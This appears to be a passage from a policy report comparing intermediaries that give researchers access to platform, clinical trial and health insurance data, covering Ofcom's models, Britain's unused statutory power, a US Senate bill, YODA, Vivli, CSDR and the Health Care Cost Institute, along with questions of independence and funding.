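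### Ofcom's three models

Britain has not yet decided who should do these jobs. The Online Safety Act 2023 required Ofcom, the communications regulator, to report on researchers' access to data, and Ofcom published *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* in July 2025. It drew on EDMO's 2022 report and judged that intermediaries were potentially the most effective way to overcome the obstacles it had found. It described three models, in each of which the intermediary would vet researchers, set common rules and mediate disputes.

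| Model | Who vets | Who holds the data | Cost | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access intermediary | Intermediary | Platform | Mostly the platform's; the intermediary pays for the interface | Mainly public data; no power to demand a particular dataset |
| Notice to service intermediary | Intermediary; the platform also assesses each request | Platform | Both sides pay for staff to handle each request | Complex and slow; platforms may keep wide discretion to refuse |
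| Repository intermediary | Intermediary | Intermediary (local version) or platform (virtual version) | Potentially the highest, mostly the intermediary's | Attractive to attackers; combined data make people easier to identify |

Ofcom did not estimate the cost of any of the models in detail, so the table can only compare them roughly. Ofcom expected that giving a regulator power over platform-run access would be far cheaper than creating an intermediary.

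A **direct access intermediary** would run the interface through which approved researchers access data on a platform's own servers. It would add common rules and a neutral arbiter to a system in which platforms otherwise deal with researchers themselves. But platforms would still largely decide which data count as public, and a change to their products or APIs could interrupt a multi-year study.

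Under the **notice to service** model, researchers would ask for a specific dataset, which could include private and specially protected data. The intermediary would vet the researchers and their proposal, and the platform would consider its trade secrets and security. The intermediary and the platform would then decide together whether to grant access. Ofcom thought this was the closest of the three models to Article 40(4), but in the EU a regulator decides and the platform can object only on narrow grounds. Ofcom warned that an intermediary with a limited role would leave platforms free to reject many requests.

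British researchers would be better off than their EU colleagues in one respect, because a platform that refused an accredited researcher would have to explain why in detail, and the researcher could appeal to the intermediary. Some people have accused companies of using lawsuits to intimidate their critics, and Ofcom also suggested that mediation could give researchers some initial protection from legal costs.

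A **repository intermediary** could be local or virtual. A local repository would store copies of data that platforms send at regular intervals. If a platform later withdrew, as Facebook did when it restricted its APIs in April 2018, researchers would keep the data it had already delivered. But an error in one delivery would last at least until the next, and researchers couldn't follow events as they happened. A virtual repository would give researchers access to data that stay with the platform. It would probably cost less and could offer live data, but the platform could disrupt it by changing its systems.

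Ofcom expected a repository to take over legal responsibility for the data, which might reassure platforms. Platforms would still be responsible for their own part in preparing and sharing the data, and they would have to assign staff to collect, process and transfer it.

In the EDMO trial, CASD acted much like a local repository, except that a separate intermediary handled the vetting. The executive summary of Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025) suggests a similar division of responsibility between a technical body and a governance body. It also recommends combining several routes to access, because no single model would meet every researcher's needs.

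Ofcom didn't propose a particular organisation for the job, and was unsure whether any existing authority had the skills. It cited a 2020 report in which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, doubted that an online safety regulator would be the best judge of researchers' requests. The centre recommended considering an expert, independent third party for these decisions. The EU has instead given them to regulators.

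### Britain's unused power

Before Ofcom's report came out, Parliament gave the government the power to create an intermediary. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added section 154A to the Online Safety Act. That section lets the Secretary of State make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers. The regulations can put Ofcom or another suitable body in charge, and can establish a new body for the purpose.

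Such a body could be much stronger than anything EDMO proposed. The regulations can provide for formal notices that order a company to supply data, backed by fines and criminal offences. They can also grant enforcement powers of inspection and audit, which could give someone outside the company the right to check how it produced a dataset. Fees from applicants and companies could help fund the system. Mandatory company fees would leave the intermediary less dependent on companies than voluntary contributions would, although high applicant fees would shut out poorer researchers.

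All of this depends on regulations that the government does not have to make. Section 154A has been fully in force since 20 August 2025. Before using the power, the government must consult Ofcom, the data protection regulator and representatives of companies and researchers, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first regulations. Parallel Parliament's *Internet: Safety* (2026) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra's answer for the government on 30 March 2026 that it had not yet published a consultation. She said that officials were still designing a framework with Ofcom, the public research funder UKRI, researchers and companies. There is no public sign that the government has made regulations since.

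In September 2026 the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, an expert group set up by a UKRI programme, recommended a new statutory intermediary to help manage accreditation, data governance and secure access. Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026) calls this the most significant of the taskforce's three proposals. The other two would make it easier for researchers to collect public data automatically from websites and for users to donate their own data. The taskforce's members came from academia, regulation, policy and civil society, so its support doesn't show that platforms would accept an intermediary.

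Boutopoulou (2026), lead author of the taskforce's report, explained in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms* that the taskforce wanted to build the intermediary in stages, starting with the law and governance. Boutopoulou wrote that decisions were still needed on the body's governance, funding, technical design and relations with platforms and researchers. EDMO's second working group had left some of the same questions unanswered in 2023. Britain does have a law that could oblige companies to take part.

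### The US bill

The *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), a bill in the US Senate, would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) run a programme to vet and approve projects and researchers, in consultation with the FTC. The NSF is the federal agency that funds much of America's academic research.

An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), shows how the two agencies might divide the work. The NSF would review applications and, after consulting the FTC, publish the criteria for identifying the data a project needs. The FTC would examine each application for privacy and security risks, then set safeguards that both the platform and the researchers must follow. Platforms would thus lose control over vetting and the terms of access, as they have in the EU.

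This division of labour has two advantages. The NSF already assesses research proposals and knows where to find reviewers, which was difficult in EDMO's trial. Meta has also twice cited its dealings with the FTC as a reason to limit researchers' access, and it would struggle to do so if the FTC had written the safeguards itself. However, both agencies belong to the federal government. They would be independent of the platforms, but a researcher whose work embarrassed the administration might have less reason to trust them.

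According to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary of the 2025 bill, researchers could apply only if they worked at US universities or nonprofits and their projects were noncommercial and in the public interest. They could not request direct messages, biometric data or precise locations.

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the bill on 1 December 2025. The *Washington Post* editorial board had endorsed an earlier version in January 2022, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026). The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and there is no sign that the committee has sent it to the full Senate. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

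## Clinical trial and health insurance data: intermediaries in regular operation

Britain and the United States are still deciding whether to create an intermediary for social media data. Medicine has had intermediaries since 2013, and most of the companies that use them joined without being legally required to. Drug and device makers hold a record for every patient in their clinical trials. Journal articles mostly report averages, but an outsider with access to the individual records can recalculate a result, study a subgroup such as older women, or combine several trials.

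The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) handle requests for clinical trial data. The Health Care Cost Institute gives researchers access to insurance claims, the records of what insurers pay for each treatment.

### How Yale got control of Johnson & Johnson's data

YODA began in 2011 with a dispute over rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow, which Medtronic sold for use in spinal surgery. Critics argued that papers from company-sponsored trials had understated its side effects. Medtronic gave Yale the patient records from all its trials of the product, including unpublished ones, and Yale had two outside teams analyse them separately.

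Both teams published in June 2013, and their analyses of data the company itself had provided contradicted the account in the published trials. Neither found that rhBMP-2 eased patients' pain meaningfully more than an ordinary bone graft did, and one concluded that the earlier papers had misrepresented the product's harms.

Yale had commissioned those two reviews. Medtronic's data then became available to anyone with a sound proposal. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) reports only four requests. YODA approved all four, and two led to papers. No requests arrived after January 2014, and Medtronic stopped sharing the data in 2015.

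By then YODA had a much larger partner, Johnson & Johnson (J&J). Yale Alumni Magazine's *This just in* traces the agreement to a friendship between Harlan Krumholz, who headed YODA, and J&J's chief medical officer. The two sides reached agreement on 6 January 2014 after 16 months of negotiations, according to the Yale Daily News, and Johnson & Johnson (2014) announced it later that month. Researchers could start requesting data in October. The whole process took about as long as Facebook's troubled URLs project, but J&J settled the terms before it promised anyone data.

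The agreement at first covered J&J's drug trials, except for phase I studies, the small early tests that often use healthy volunteers. J&J added medical devices in 2015 and some consumer products in 2017. By January 2026, YODA listed over 500 trials, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, a guide for applicants. Its only partners then were J&J and Kenvue, the consumer business J&J had spun off.

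### From request to analysis

A researcher starts with YODA's public list of trials, which links to supporting documents, such as protocols and statistical analysis plans, that serve as a codebook. Researchers can also ask about trials that aren't on the list.

The lead researcher must work for an institution that can oversee research and sign contracts, such as a university, hospital or government agency. The proposal must explain the scientific purpose and show that the data could answer the research question. Yale's reviewers assess it without seeing who submitted it or who is funding the work. If they can't judge its merit, they ask outside experts and then consult YODA's steering committee of independent specialists in clinical research and ethics.

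J&J also looks at each request without knowing who made it. The company checks whether the trials recorded the necessary variables and whether it still has to remove identifying details. It reports any similar analysis it has under way, but this isn't a ground for refusal. YODA makes the decision and publishes it along with the reviews and the company's assessment.

The researcher's institution then signs a data use agreement with Yale, not with J&J. Researchers may not try to identify patients or use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes. They must tell the company about any notable safety findings, because the law requires manufacturers to report these to regulators. Access lasts a year, and researchers can apply for more time. YODA aims to decide within 30 days of receiving an application and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement.

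Researchers normally analyse the data on a secure platform that lets them download results but not patient records. When they finish, they must make their findings public and send YODA a copy of any manuscript before publication. J&J has no say over the text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023), a case study of the partnership. Researchers can return to the data for five years to answer questions about their published results.

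#### The limits of Yale's authority

Joanne Waldstreicher, then J&J's chief medical officer, said the company was the first to give an outside party "full decision rights on access", as quoted in Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017). Yale has the final say on requests for trials that are ready to share, but if a trial isn't yet on the platform, J&J assesses whether it can legally and practically provide the data. The Future of Privacy Forum's statement that J&J can't restrict sharing for any reason is therefore too strong.

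By August 2018, YODA had answered inquiries about 207 unlisted J&J trials, of which 83 (40%) were unavailable. Most of the reasons were ordinary: the trial was still running or had only just finished, it was outside the agreement's scope, the drug was awaiting approval, or another company part-owned the data and had not agreed to share them. Even so, Yale has more control over who uses the data than over which data are available.

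J&J also helps fund YODA, which charges researchers nothing. Industry partners had covered the project's entire cost up to 2018. Ross and colleagues, who include employees of J&J and Medtronic, doubted that this could last if smaller companies and universities took part. Its funding doesn't give J&J a vote on requests, but the project would struggle if its main partner left.

J&J had early fears about sharing its data, but its representatives told the Future of Privacy Forum that none of the predicted worst cases had happened. By 2018, YODA had received no reports of anyone passing data on.

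### Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com

Companies keep more power under the other two systems. Vivli, a nonprofit, runs its own data repository and secure analysis platform for 59 contributors, including Pfizer, Roche and AstraZeneca. Vivli first checks that an application is complete. The company then checks whether it can supply the data, and a panel judges the science.

Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) describes a four-member panel whose decisions companies can't influence or overturn. But companies don't have to use this panel, and some that do may still decline requests that fall outside their own sharing criteria. At Pfizer, an independent panel makes the final decision only when the company rejects a request on scientific merit.

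CSDR serves a group of drug companies and research funders. A software company, ideaPoint, owns and operates its website, while the Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation, administers the review panel. The companies see each proposal before the panel does. According to CSDR's *Review of Requests*, they can decline it if it competes with their own publication plans and, in exceptional cases, if some of them see a competitive risk. Researchers can't appeal the panel's decision. They also sign their agreement with the company, whereas YODA's users deal only with Yale.

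| | YODA | Vivli | CSDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the science | Yale | Vivli's independent panel, or another reviewer the company uses | Independent panel administered by the Wellcome Trust |
| Where researchers analyse the data | Secure platform that J&J licenses | Vivli's own secure platform | Shared secure workspace |
| Can a company refuse? | Not if the trial is ready to share; it can find other trials unavailable | Yes, if the request doesn't meet its criteria | Yes, before the panel sees the proposal |

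#### How companies use their veto

Vivli and CSDR answer criticism of these vetoes by publishing them. Vivli names the company, the proposal and the reason for each refusal. Many refusals were hard to avoid, for instance because the trial never collected the data or the patients' consent didn't allow sharing. But in 25 entries on the April 2026 list, the stated reason is competition with the company's publication plan. AbbVie turned down a study on predicting survival in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia because of a potential conflict of interest and a potential competitive risk.

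Some of the refused proposals would have checked the companies' work. Regeneron declined to supply two studies for a reanalysis of survival results in major cancer trials, saying the request fell outside its policy. Boehringer Ingelheim gave the same reason for rejecting a project on how easily someone could identify patients in anonymised trial data. A public list lets outsiders see which companies refuse most often and what reasons they give, though a one-line reason doesn't show whether a refusal was fair.

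Companies rarely blocked a submitted CSDR proposal on competitive grounds. CSDR's *Metrics* page records only two proposals out of 757 that ended because of a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Companies refused far more often when researchers asked about trials that weren't on CSDR's list. Up to September 2022, researchers had inquired about roughly 1,790 such trials, and companies refused 1,034 (58%). GSK agreed to 71% of these inquiries and Eisai to 9%. Researchers who are refused at this stage never submit a proposal, so these refusals don't lower the panel's approval rate.

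### Requests, approvals and papers

| Body | Period | Requests | Approved | Refused | Resulting papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODA (J&J data) | October 2014 to August 2018 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 12 |
| YODA | Up to January 2026 | – | – | – | 215, from 166 projects |
| CSDR | May 2013 to April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 91 by the panel, including advice to resubmit | 129 projects published |
| Vivli | Up to November 2022 | 621 | 342 | 62 | – |
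| Vivli | Up to 1 October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 281 | 646 |

The earlier Vivli figures come from Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022), and the later ones come from Vivli itself. Requests more than tripled in under four years. Counting requests still in progress, the later outcomes add up to more than the total number of requests, probably because companies can give different answers to the same request.

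CSDR has declined since 2017. By July of that year, it had received 335 requests and listed more than 3,460 trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *CSDR Expands Access to Data from 3,460 Clinical Trials* (2017). Over the next seven years or so, it received only 422 more requests, and its list shrank to 3,072 trials. GSK, Roche and several other companies that had used CSDR are now also listed as Vivli data contributors.

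YODA hadn't rejected any J&J requests by August 2018, but its reviewers had sent back 36 of the first 100 proposals for clarification or more detail, and researchers never resubmitted two of those. Other researchers withdrew because the data couldn't answer their question or their software wouldn't run on the platform.

#### Why so few requests end in a paper

*Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* cites earlier work showing that 18.6% of requests to CSDR, 16.8% to YODA and 6.5% to Vivli had led to a publication. It also cites a review showing that researchers had requested only 15.7% of more than 3,000 datasets on three early platforms, including YODA and CSDR.

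Vivli's figure was low partly because research takes years and Vivli was the newest of the three. It now reports 29 papers for every 100 requests, although one project can produce several papers. At CSDR, about a third of the projects whose data were ready had published by 2024 (129 of 374), and another 47 expected to.

Researchers drop out more often than reviewers turn them down. They have withdrawn 865 requests from Vivli, three times as many as it lists as denied. Some may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal or got tired of waiting. CSDR's figures for the full time from application to access, which averaged five and a half months, include only four of the 47 teams that applied in 2021. Researchers had abandoned 19 of the 82 YODA projects that had received J&J data by August 2018, because they lacked the time or the statistical skill to work on the platform.

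The platforms themselves deter researchers. Users of YODA's platform complained that it was hard to learn and sometimes closed without warning, so that they lost their work. They also had trouble adding data from other trials, which they would need to do for a meta-analysis, a study that pools results. Rydzewska, Stewart and Tierney (2022), in *Sharing individual participant data*, concluded from long experience of such studies that not all the new systems let researchers get the full benefit of individual records.

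YODA responded with an exception process for researchers who can show that the platform won't work for their project. They may receive the data directly if they can keep the data secure. The January 2026 guide also says researchers can upload approved datasets and use common statistical programs such as R and Stata.

Usage rates also depend on which trials a body lists. YODA starts with the trials it expects researchers to want and prepares others on request. By 2018, researchers had requested 68% of its listed trials, compared with about 15% on platforms that prepared their data in advance. Preparing thousands of trials that nobody has requested is expensive and lowers the usage rate.

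#### Checking a company's results

Many campaigners wanted access to trial data so that outsiders could check published results. Few early users did this, according to Pink Sheet's *Open Trial Databases Not Widely Popular*, which covered an analysis of three platforms by Ann Marie Navar of the Duke Clinical Research Institute. At YODA, 24 of the first 100 requests aimed to validate an earlier study, while 57 asked new questions. This may be partly because academics get less credit for confirming a known result than for a new finding.

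New questions can still matter to the company that supplied the data. Lawrence Mbuagbaw of McMaster University used records from YODA and other sources to review the evidence on bedaquiline for the World Health Organization. The review informed global guidance on the use of bedaquiline, which is J&J's drug for tuberculosis that resists standard treatment.

### The Health Care Cost Institute

In 2011 four US health insurers, Aetna, Humana, Kaiser Permanente and UnitedHealth Group, agreed to pool their claims data, which record what treatment costs, in a new nonprofit called the Health Care Cost Institute (HCCI). The insurers also provided HCCI's early funding. Under the original terms, they would supply data regularly but couldn't see the pooled result, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 Leading Health Insurers to Share Claims Data With Non-Profit Group*.

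The pooled data soon changed researchers' views of health costs. Policymakers had cited places such as Rochester, Minnesota, as models of efficiency because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, spent relatively little on treatment there. A 2015 study led by the economist Zack Cooper used HCCI's data to show that private insurers paid a lot in some of the same places.

#### UnitedHealthcare leaves

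In January 2019 UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, stopped supplying new data. According to Becker's Payer Issues, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the company, like many others, was reviewing its research partnerships to reduce security and privacy risks. The insurer kept other research partnerships, including one with the Mayo Clinic through OptumLabs, its own research venture, so it was still willing to share data on terms it negotiated itself.

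Researchers lost access in stages, rather than all at once as they had when Facebook restricted its APIs. The Star Tribune reported that HCCI would approve up to ten new outside projects with UnitedHealthcare's data by the end of June, and that its research partners could keep using the combined dataset until the end of 2022. But the UnitedHealthcare records stopped at 2017. A researcher who studied childbirth with HCCI's data told the newspaper that a smaller dataset would make it harder to apply findings to the whole market and to study rare conditions.

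Other suppliers' continued participation then looked less certain. Humana had committed to sharing data only until the end of 2019. HCCI later stopped accepting applications for its existing dataset, citing changes in its agreements with the insurers, and said it was building a new one for 2020.

In November 2019 HCCI announced a multiyear deal with Blue Health Intelligence, the data arm of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS companies enter multiyear data-sharing deal with HCCI* reported that Blue Health Intelligence would contribute claims from more than 190 million Americans. HCCI at one point advertised a smaller dataset for researchers, covering more than 50 million people for 2012 to 2022, about a third of Americans with employer-sponsored insurance.

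By 2026 the figure had fallen to just over 35 million people for 2012 to 2023, according to the Health Care Cost Institute's *Data Access Hub*. HCCI didn't explain the drop. It had also paused access while it updated the older records, and planned to restore it in July 2026. An intermediary can replace a supplier that leaves, but a researcher following the same patients or prices over ten years can't easily swap one insurer's customers for another's.

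HCCI has since joined a business group, the National Alliance of Healthcare Purchaser Coalitions, to build a collection of claims data with employers. This could make HCCI less dependent on insurers.

#### The insurers' right to review

HCCI's custody rules are much like YODA's. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, hosts the data in a secure environment, and staff check everything that researchers bring in or take out. Unlike at YODA, researchers pay a fee for each project.

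The larger difference is that the companies see the research before the public does. A scientific committee first reviews each application. The proposal then goes to the Data Integrity Committee, whose members represent the organisations that supply the data, for a review of up to 45 days. Researchers must also send this committee every paper and presentation at least 45 days before releasing it.

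HCCI says the committee doesn't act as a peer reviewer and looks only for material misrepresentation of the data. Insurers know their own billing records best and may catch errors. They also get more than six weeks' notice of an unwelcome finding, and only representatives of the supplying companies sit on the committee that decides what counts as misrepresentation.

#### A deal without an intermediary

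UnitedHealthcare had also given claims data directly to Cooper and colleagues at Yale for research on surprise billing, in which patients at a hospital their insurance covers get a large bill from a doctor it doesn't cover. TeamHealth, a staffing company that the research criticised and that was suing UnitedHealthcare, provided The Intercept (2021) with the insurer's emails about two of the resulting papers.

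The emails show that executives followed the work for almost two years and suggested changes. One executive wanted the paper to recommend that hospitals include their doctors in contracts with insurers, and a later version made a similar proposal. According to The Intercept, an addendum to the data agreement let the company oppose publication, and the agreement kept the company's name out of the papers. Readers therefore couldn't know that the data came from an insurer with a stake in the findings.

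UnitedHealthcare said it had no editorial control, and a Yale spokesperson said the university's agreements protect researchers from outside influence. Other researchers later replicated the findings with different data. The emails are better evidence of influence over how the results were framed than of errors in them. At YODA, a company would have had no such contact with the researchers unless they asked for it, and the source of the data would have been public.

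### Pressure to take part

Drug companies had several reasons to accept an intermediary. Disputes such as the one over rhBMP-2 had damaged trust in company trials. In 2013 the European and American drug industry associations published joint principles for sharing trial data, and J&J looked for an independent body partly to meet them. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the EU, was drafting a policy to publish trial data itself, and a company that moved early could help write the rules.

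Medical journal editors added pressure later, but less than planned. In January 2016 an international committee of editors proposed requiring authors to share patient records within six months of publishing a trial. The rule that took effect in July 2018 required authors only to state whether they would share them, as *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* recounts. By then J&J had been sharing data for almost four years, so journal rules can't explain its decision to share.

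Insurers can sell policies without a regulator approving their claims data or a journal publishing them. HCCI therefore depended on insurers' goodwill, and UnitedHealthcare could leave without any obvious penalty.

Social media companies were in much the same position in 2018. They could launch a feature without running a trial or showing anyone the results, and no journal could hold back a product by refusing to publish a paper. Bad publicity also discouraged them from sharing data. Facebook's crisis came from letting an outsider take users' data, so sharing more with academics looked like repeating the mistake. Medtronic's critics, by contrast, had accused it of hiding evidence, and it could answer them by opening its records.

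## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The medical intermediaries have delivered data to many research teams, but the social media projects have done much worse. Social Science One delivered its main dataset about 18 months late, EDMO's trial delivered one of its two datasets, and regulators using Article 40(4) of the DSA had delivered nothing by mid-September 2026. Those regulators perform most of an intermediary's functions, though they are not intermediaries in the strict sense. The table omits EDMO's permanent body and the British and American proposals because none of them has handled a request.

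| Body | Who vets | Who holds the data | Who checks the data | Who can refuse | Who pays | What the company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Its academics and outside reviewers | Facebook | In practice, only Facebook | Social Science One; Facebook on legal or privacy grounds | Foundations for the research; Facebook for preparing data | Goodwill |
| EDMO's trial | Mock intermediary advises, regulators decide | CASD | Researchers, who ran out of time | Regulators; the companies, through their contracts | EDMO, with EU money | Practice for the DSA |
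| Regulators under Article 40(4) | Regulators | Platform or outside operator | Nobody in particular | Regulators; platforms can object on two grounds | Regulators; platforms pay for mediation | It can't opt out, and risks a fine if it refuses |
| YODA | Yale | Secure platform that J&J licenses | Researchers, using trial documents | Yale; J&J if a trial isn't ready to share | Industry partners, mainly J&J | Credit for openness |
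| Vivli | Independent panel or the company's chosen reviewer | Vivli | Researchers | Panel or company | Members and other funders | Credit for openness, unless it joins another body |
| CSDR | Panel run by the Wellcome Trust | Shared secure workspace | Researchers | Company first, then panel | Participating companies and funders | Little, as several have moved to Vivli |
| Health Care Cost Institute | Its scientific committee | NORC | Insurers review how papers represent it | Scientific committee, after which insurers review the proposal | Insurers at first; researchers pay fees | Very little |

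In every case the company prepares its own data, and no outside body seems to audit that data routinely. The cases differ more in how easily a company can leave and how much say it keeps over requests.

### Does a legal duty make companies deliver?

The Health Care Cost Institute is the best evidence that a legal duty to share data matters. No law required UnitedHealthcare to share its claims data, so it could stop, and researchers could do nothing about it. YODA is evidence against this, because J&J has supplied trial data through it since 2014 even though no law requires J&J to use an intermediary.

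A duty to provide data might still be enough on its own, even if companies sometimes provide it without one. Article 40(4) doesn't yet provide evidence either way, since no platform seems to have received a formal request. The separate duty to share public data, under Article 40(12), has been tested more. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, set up fake accounts on Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded over 4,000 posts recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts through the interfaces that Meta and TikTok offer researchers. Up to about half were missing. For one Instagram post, Meta's research interface offered 100 of the 236 pieces of information that the browser received.

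Two accounts that mostly followed politics are not a representative sample of either platform. Some Instagram posts may also have disappeared in the months before the researchers searched for them, and both companies have since changed what they count as public. But the European Commission reached a similar view when it preliminarily found both companies in breach of Article 40(12), partly because their tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data.

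In February 2020, King and Persily urged the Commission and the FTC to consider legally requiring companies to share privacy-protected data with academics. Such a requirement prevents a company from withdrawing and makes it an offence to share less than it must. Someone still has to detect the shortfall, and on Instagram and TikTok two academics did so using fake accounts.

### Does final authority for the intermediary?

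YODA supports this explanation. Ross and colleagues wrote that the project requires full authority over the release of data from every company it works with. J&J accepted this condition and supplied its data.

When Social Science One launched, it announced that researchers could use any Facebook data that it judged legal to share and within the agreed scope. On paper, this authority was broader than Yale's, which doesn't cover trials that J&J has yet to prepare. But Facebook held the data, and the legality condition gave its lawyers plenty of room to object to sharing it.

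Vivli is a second counterexample, since companies can refuse requests there, yet researchers have had more than a thousand approved. Most drug companies seem to prefer keeping that power. Around 2020, *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* counted 12 companies that took requests through CSDR, 11 through Vivli and one through YODA. Companies may have had other reasons for their choice, such as wanting a service built for many sponsors. Still, a company that gives up the final decision was probably already willing to share, so the intermediary's authority may result from that willingness more than it causes data to be delivered.

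### Does data in standard form?

J&J's case also supports this explanation. The company began adopting the CDISC standards for laying out trial records in 2001 and was using them routinely by 2003. With a standard layout, the same software can work on many trials, and each trial needs less preparation before sharing. Medtronic's trials of its bone-growth protein had no common format, so the company had to pay to prepare the files, and researchers had to recode them before pooling the results. Facebook had to build its tables from scratch.

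Well-documented records are also easier to check. YODA publishes the number of patients in most of its trials and links to their entries in public registers. Of the 270 J&J trials on its list in August 2018, 252 had a clinical study report, the company's full account of the trial. A researcher would probably notice on the first day if a file was missing half the patients, whereas it was much harder to notice that Facebook's data was missing half of its American users.

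How well the data was prepared did not always determine whether researchers received it. In the EDMO trial, TikTok's dataset was ready at CASD, but the contract dispute kept it from reaching the researchers. Medtronic's files reached researchers even though they were untidy.

Standard formats don't remove the work of preparing data, either. One researcher asked YODA for all 123 trials then on its list and learned that preparing them would take more than six months. Pooling trials from several companies is even harder. According to *Establishing a Basis for Secondary Use Standards for Clinical Trials*, published in Applied Clinical Trials, sponsors differ widely in their sharing policies and in how they protect patients' data.

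None of the three explanations is enough on its own. Standard data best explain why some bodies delivered quickly, and a legal duty would be the most effective way to stop a company from leaving. Final authority explains the least about delivery, but it matters a good deal to a researcher the company would rather keep out.

### Seven cases are not many

Even this ranking is tentative. The medical bodies work with records that companies had already organized for regulators or billing, while the social media projects mostly needed datasets that nobody had built. Drug companies also had more to gain from openness than Facebook did. With so few cases, there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the companies' motives.

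The cases also share people and organizations, so they are not independent of one another. Meta supplied data to both Social Science One and the EDMO trial, and Claes de Vreese advised the first and co-signed the report on the second. Several drug companies moved from CSDR to Vivli. The Wellcome Trust, which administers CSDR's review panel, also managed the panel for Roche's data on Vivli, according to *Fenebrutinib in H1 antihistamine-refractory chronic spontaneous urticaria*, a report of a Roche trial. People who ran these bodies or supplied their data also wrote many of the accounts of them.

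One counterexample is enough to show that a legal duty isn't always necessary, or that finished data don't always reach researchers, but seven connected cases can't show how much each factor contributes. The first data deliveries under Article 40(4) could also change these conclusions considerably.

### Vetting and supply

Much of the disagreement about whether these bodies are independent comes from treating vetting and supply as the same thing. Vetting is independent if the company has no influence over who gets access, while supply is independent if the company can't decide alone which data researchers receive, how complete the data are and how long access lasts.

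Social Science One vetted researchers independently. In the announcement explaining why the data were so late, King and Persily wrote that Facebook had kept its promise to let them approve researchers without the company's involvement. EDMO likewise found that the most significant obstacles in its trial arose in providing the data, and concluded that this step matters as much as vetting.

The Meta Content Library is an even clearer example. Platforms nearly always decide who can use their research tools, but Tech Policy Press' *European Commission Issues Report on Researcher Access to Online Platform Data* identified the library as an exception because a University of Michigan archive reviewed all applications independently. In the library's interface, Bekavac and Mayer found 100 of the 236 pieces of information. An outside reviewer could approve a critic of Meta, but the critic would then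 have only the data Meta had put in the library.

Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of how much data companies make available. YODA had turned nobody away by 2018, although many of the unlisted trials that researchers asked about were unavailable. CSDR's panel reviews only requests for data that the companies are prepared to offer. In 2017, all 13 companies then using the site excluded data that would be hard to anonymise, such as small trials and studies of rare diseases, according to *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data*. Ten also warned that patients' consent might restrict new research to the drug or disease in the original trial. These are mostly good reasons for limiting access, but the panel has no power to assess them.

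Moving the data to a third party only partly limits the company's control. CASD held Meta's dataset, but Meta still set the 90-day limit. EDMO asked the Commission to ban storage and deletion rules that hinder research, even when an intermediary holds the data. Custody by the company is worse. Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in its own clean room, where it audits every script and releases only aggregated results. The group considered this disproportionate for data that are already public.

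To be independent in supply, a body would need the power to demand data that the company hasn't offered, set the period of access, and inspect how the company produced the files. Regulators under the DSA have the first two powers. Social Science One had something like the third on paper.

### Who should pay

Whoever pays for an intermediary could end up controlling it. Company money, foundation grants and public funds each carry a version of this risk.

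The objection to company fees is that an intermediary will be lenient with the firms that fund it. YODA can answer this well by pointing to the two reviews of Medtronic's product, which contradicted the published trials even though industry was paying. But YODA now depends heavily on J&J. SI-BONE, a small device maker, joined in 2016 but was no longer a partner by January 2026.

An intermediary can reduce this dependence by collecting from many companies, so that it can survive the loss of any one of them. Vivli has dozens of data contributors, and *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes its access to patient-level data as free for researchers. This works less well when the companies all want the same thing, such as a right to refuse requests, and can take their data to a rival intermediary that offers it. A compulsory fee, which Britain's unused law would allow, would at least stop them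 from withdrawing their money in protest.

Foundations have no product to protect, but they tend to move on to other projects. They planned to support Social Science One for one year, according to a joint statement by Social Science One and Facebook, but the full dataset took twenty months. Foundations are freer to be candid, as Hewlett was when it published the critical evaluation that Drinkwater summarised. Facebook seems unlikely to pay for such a document and then release it. Foundation money is probably better for starting or evaluating an intermediary than for paying its staff for ten years.

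Public money can last longer, but politicians can cut it or pressure the body that receives it. One answer is to route the money through researchers. Ross and colleagues suggested that public agencies and nonprofits could give researchers grants to cover the use of shared data, and that grants for new trials could include the cost of preparing data for others. An intermediary paid this way would depend on many separate funding decisions instead of one minister's budget. But its income would also depend on how many grants its users won, and Ross and colleagues weren't sure the idea would work when competition for grants is already so fierce.

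Few researchers can afford to pay their own way. Michael Wagner, who observed Meta's 2020 election study, thinks such research shouldn't rely wholly on the company for funding. But he told Tech Policy Press that many scholars in other countries could not have turned down Meta's money as the American academics did, because the Americans could use their universities' resources to pay for research assistants and a public relations firm.

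None of these funding sources pays for the work inside the company. J&J has its own team that prepares and anonymises trial data, and it told the Future of Privacy Forum that it also spends a considerable amount on infrastructure for secure access. A grant to an intermediary doesn't add anyone to such a team, and a company can save money or slow a project down by limiting this work.

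## How outside researchers get access to frontier AI models today

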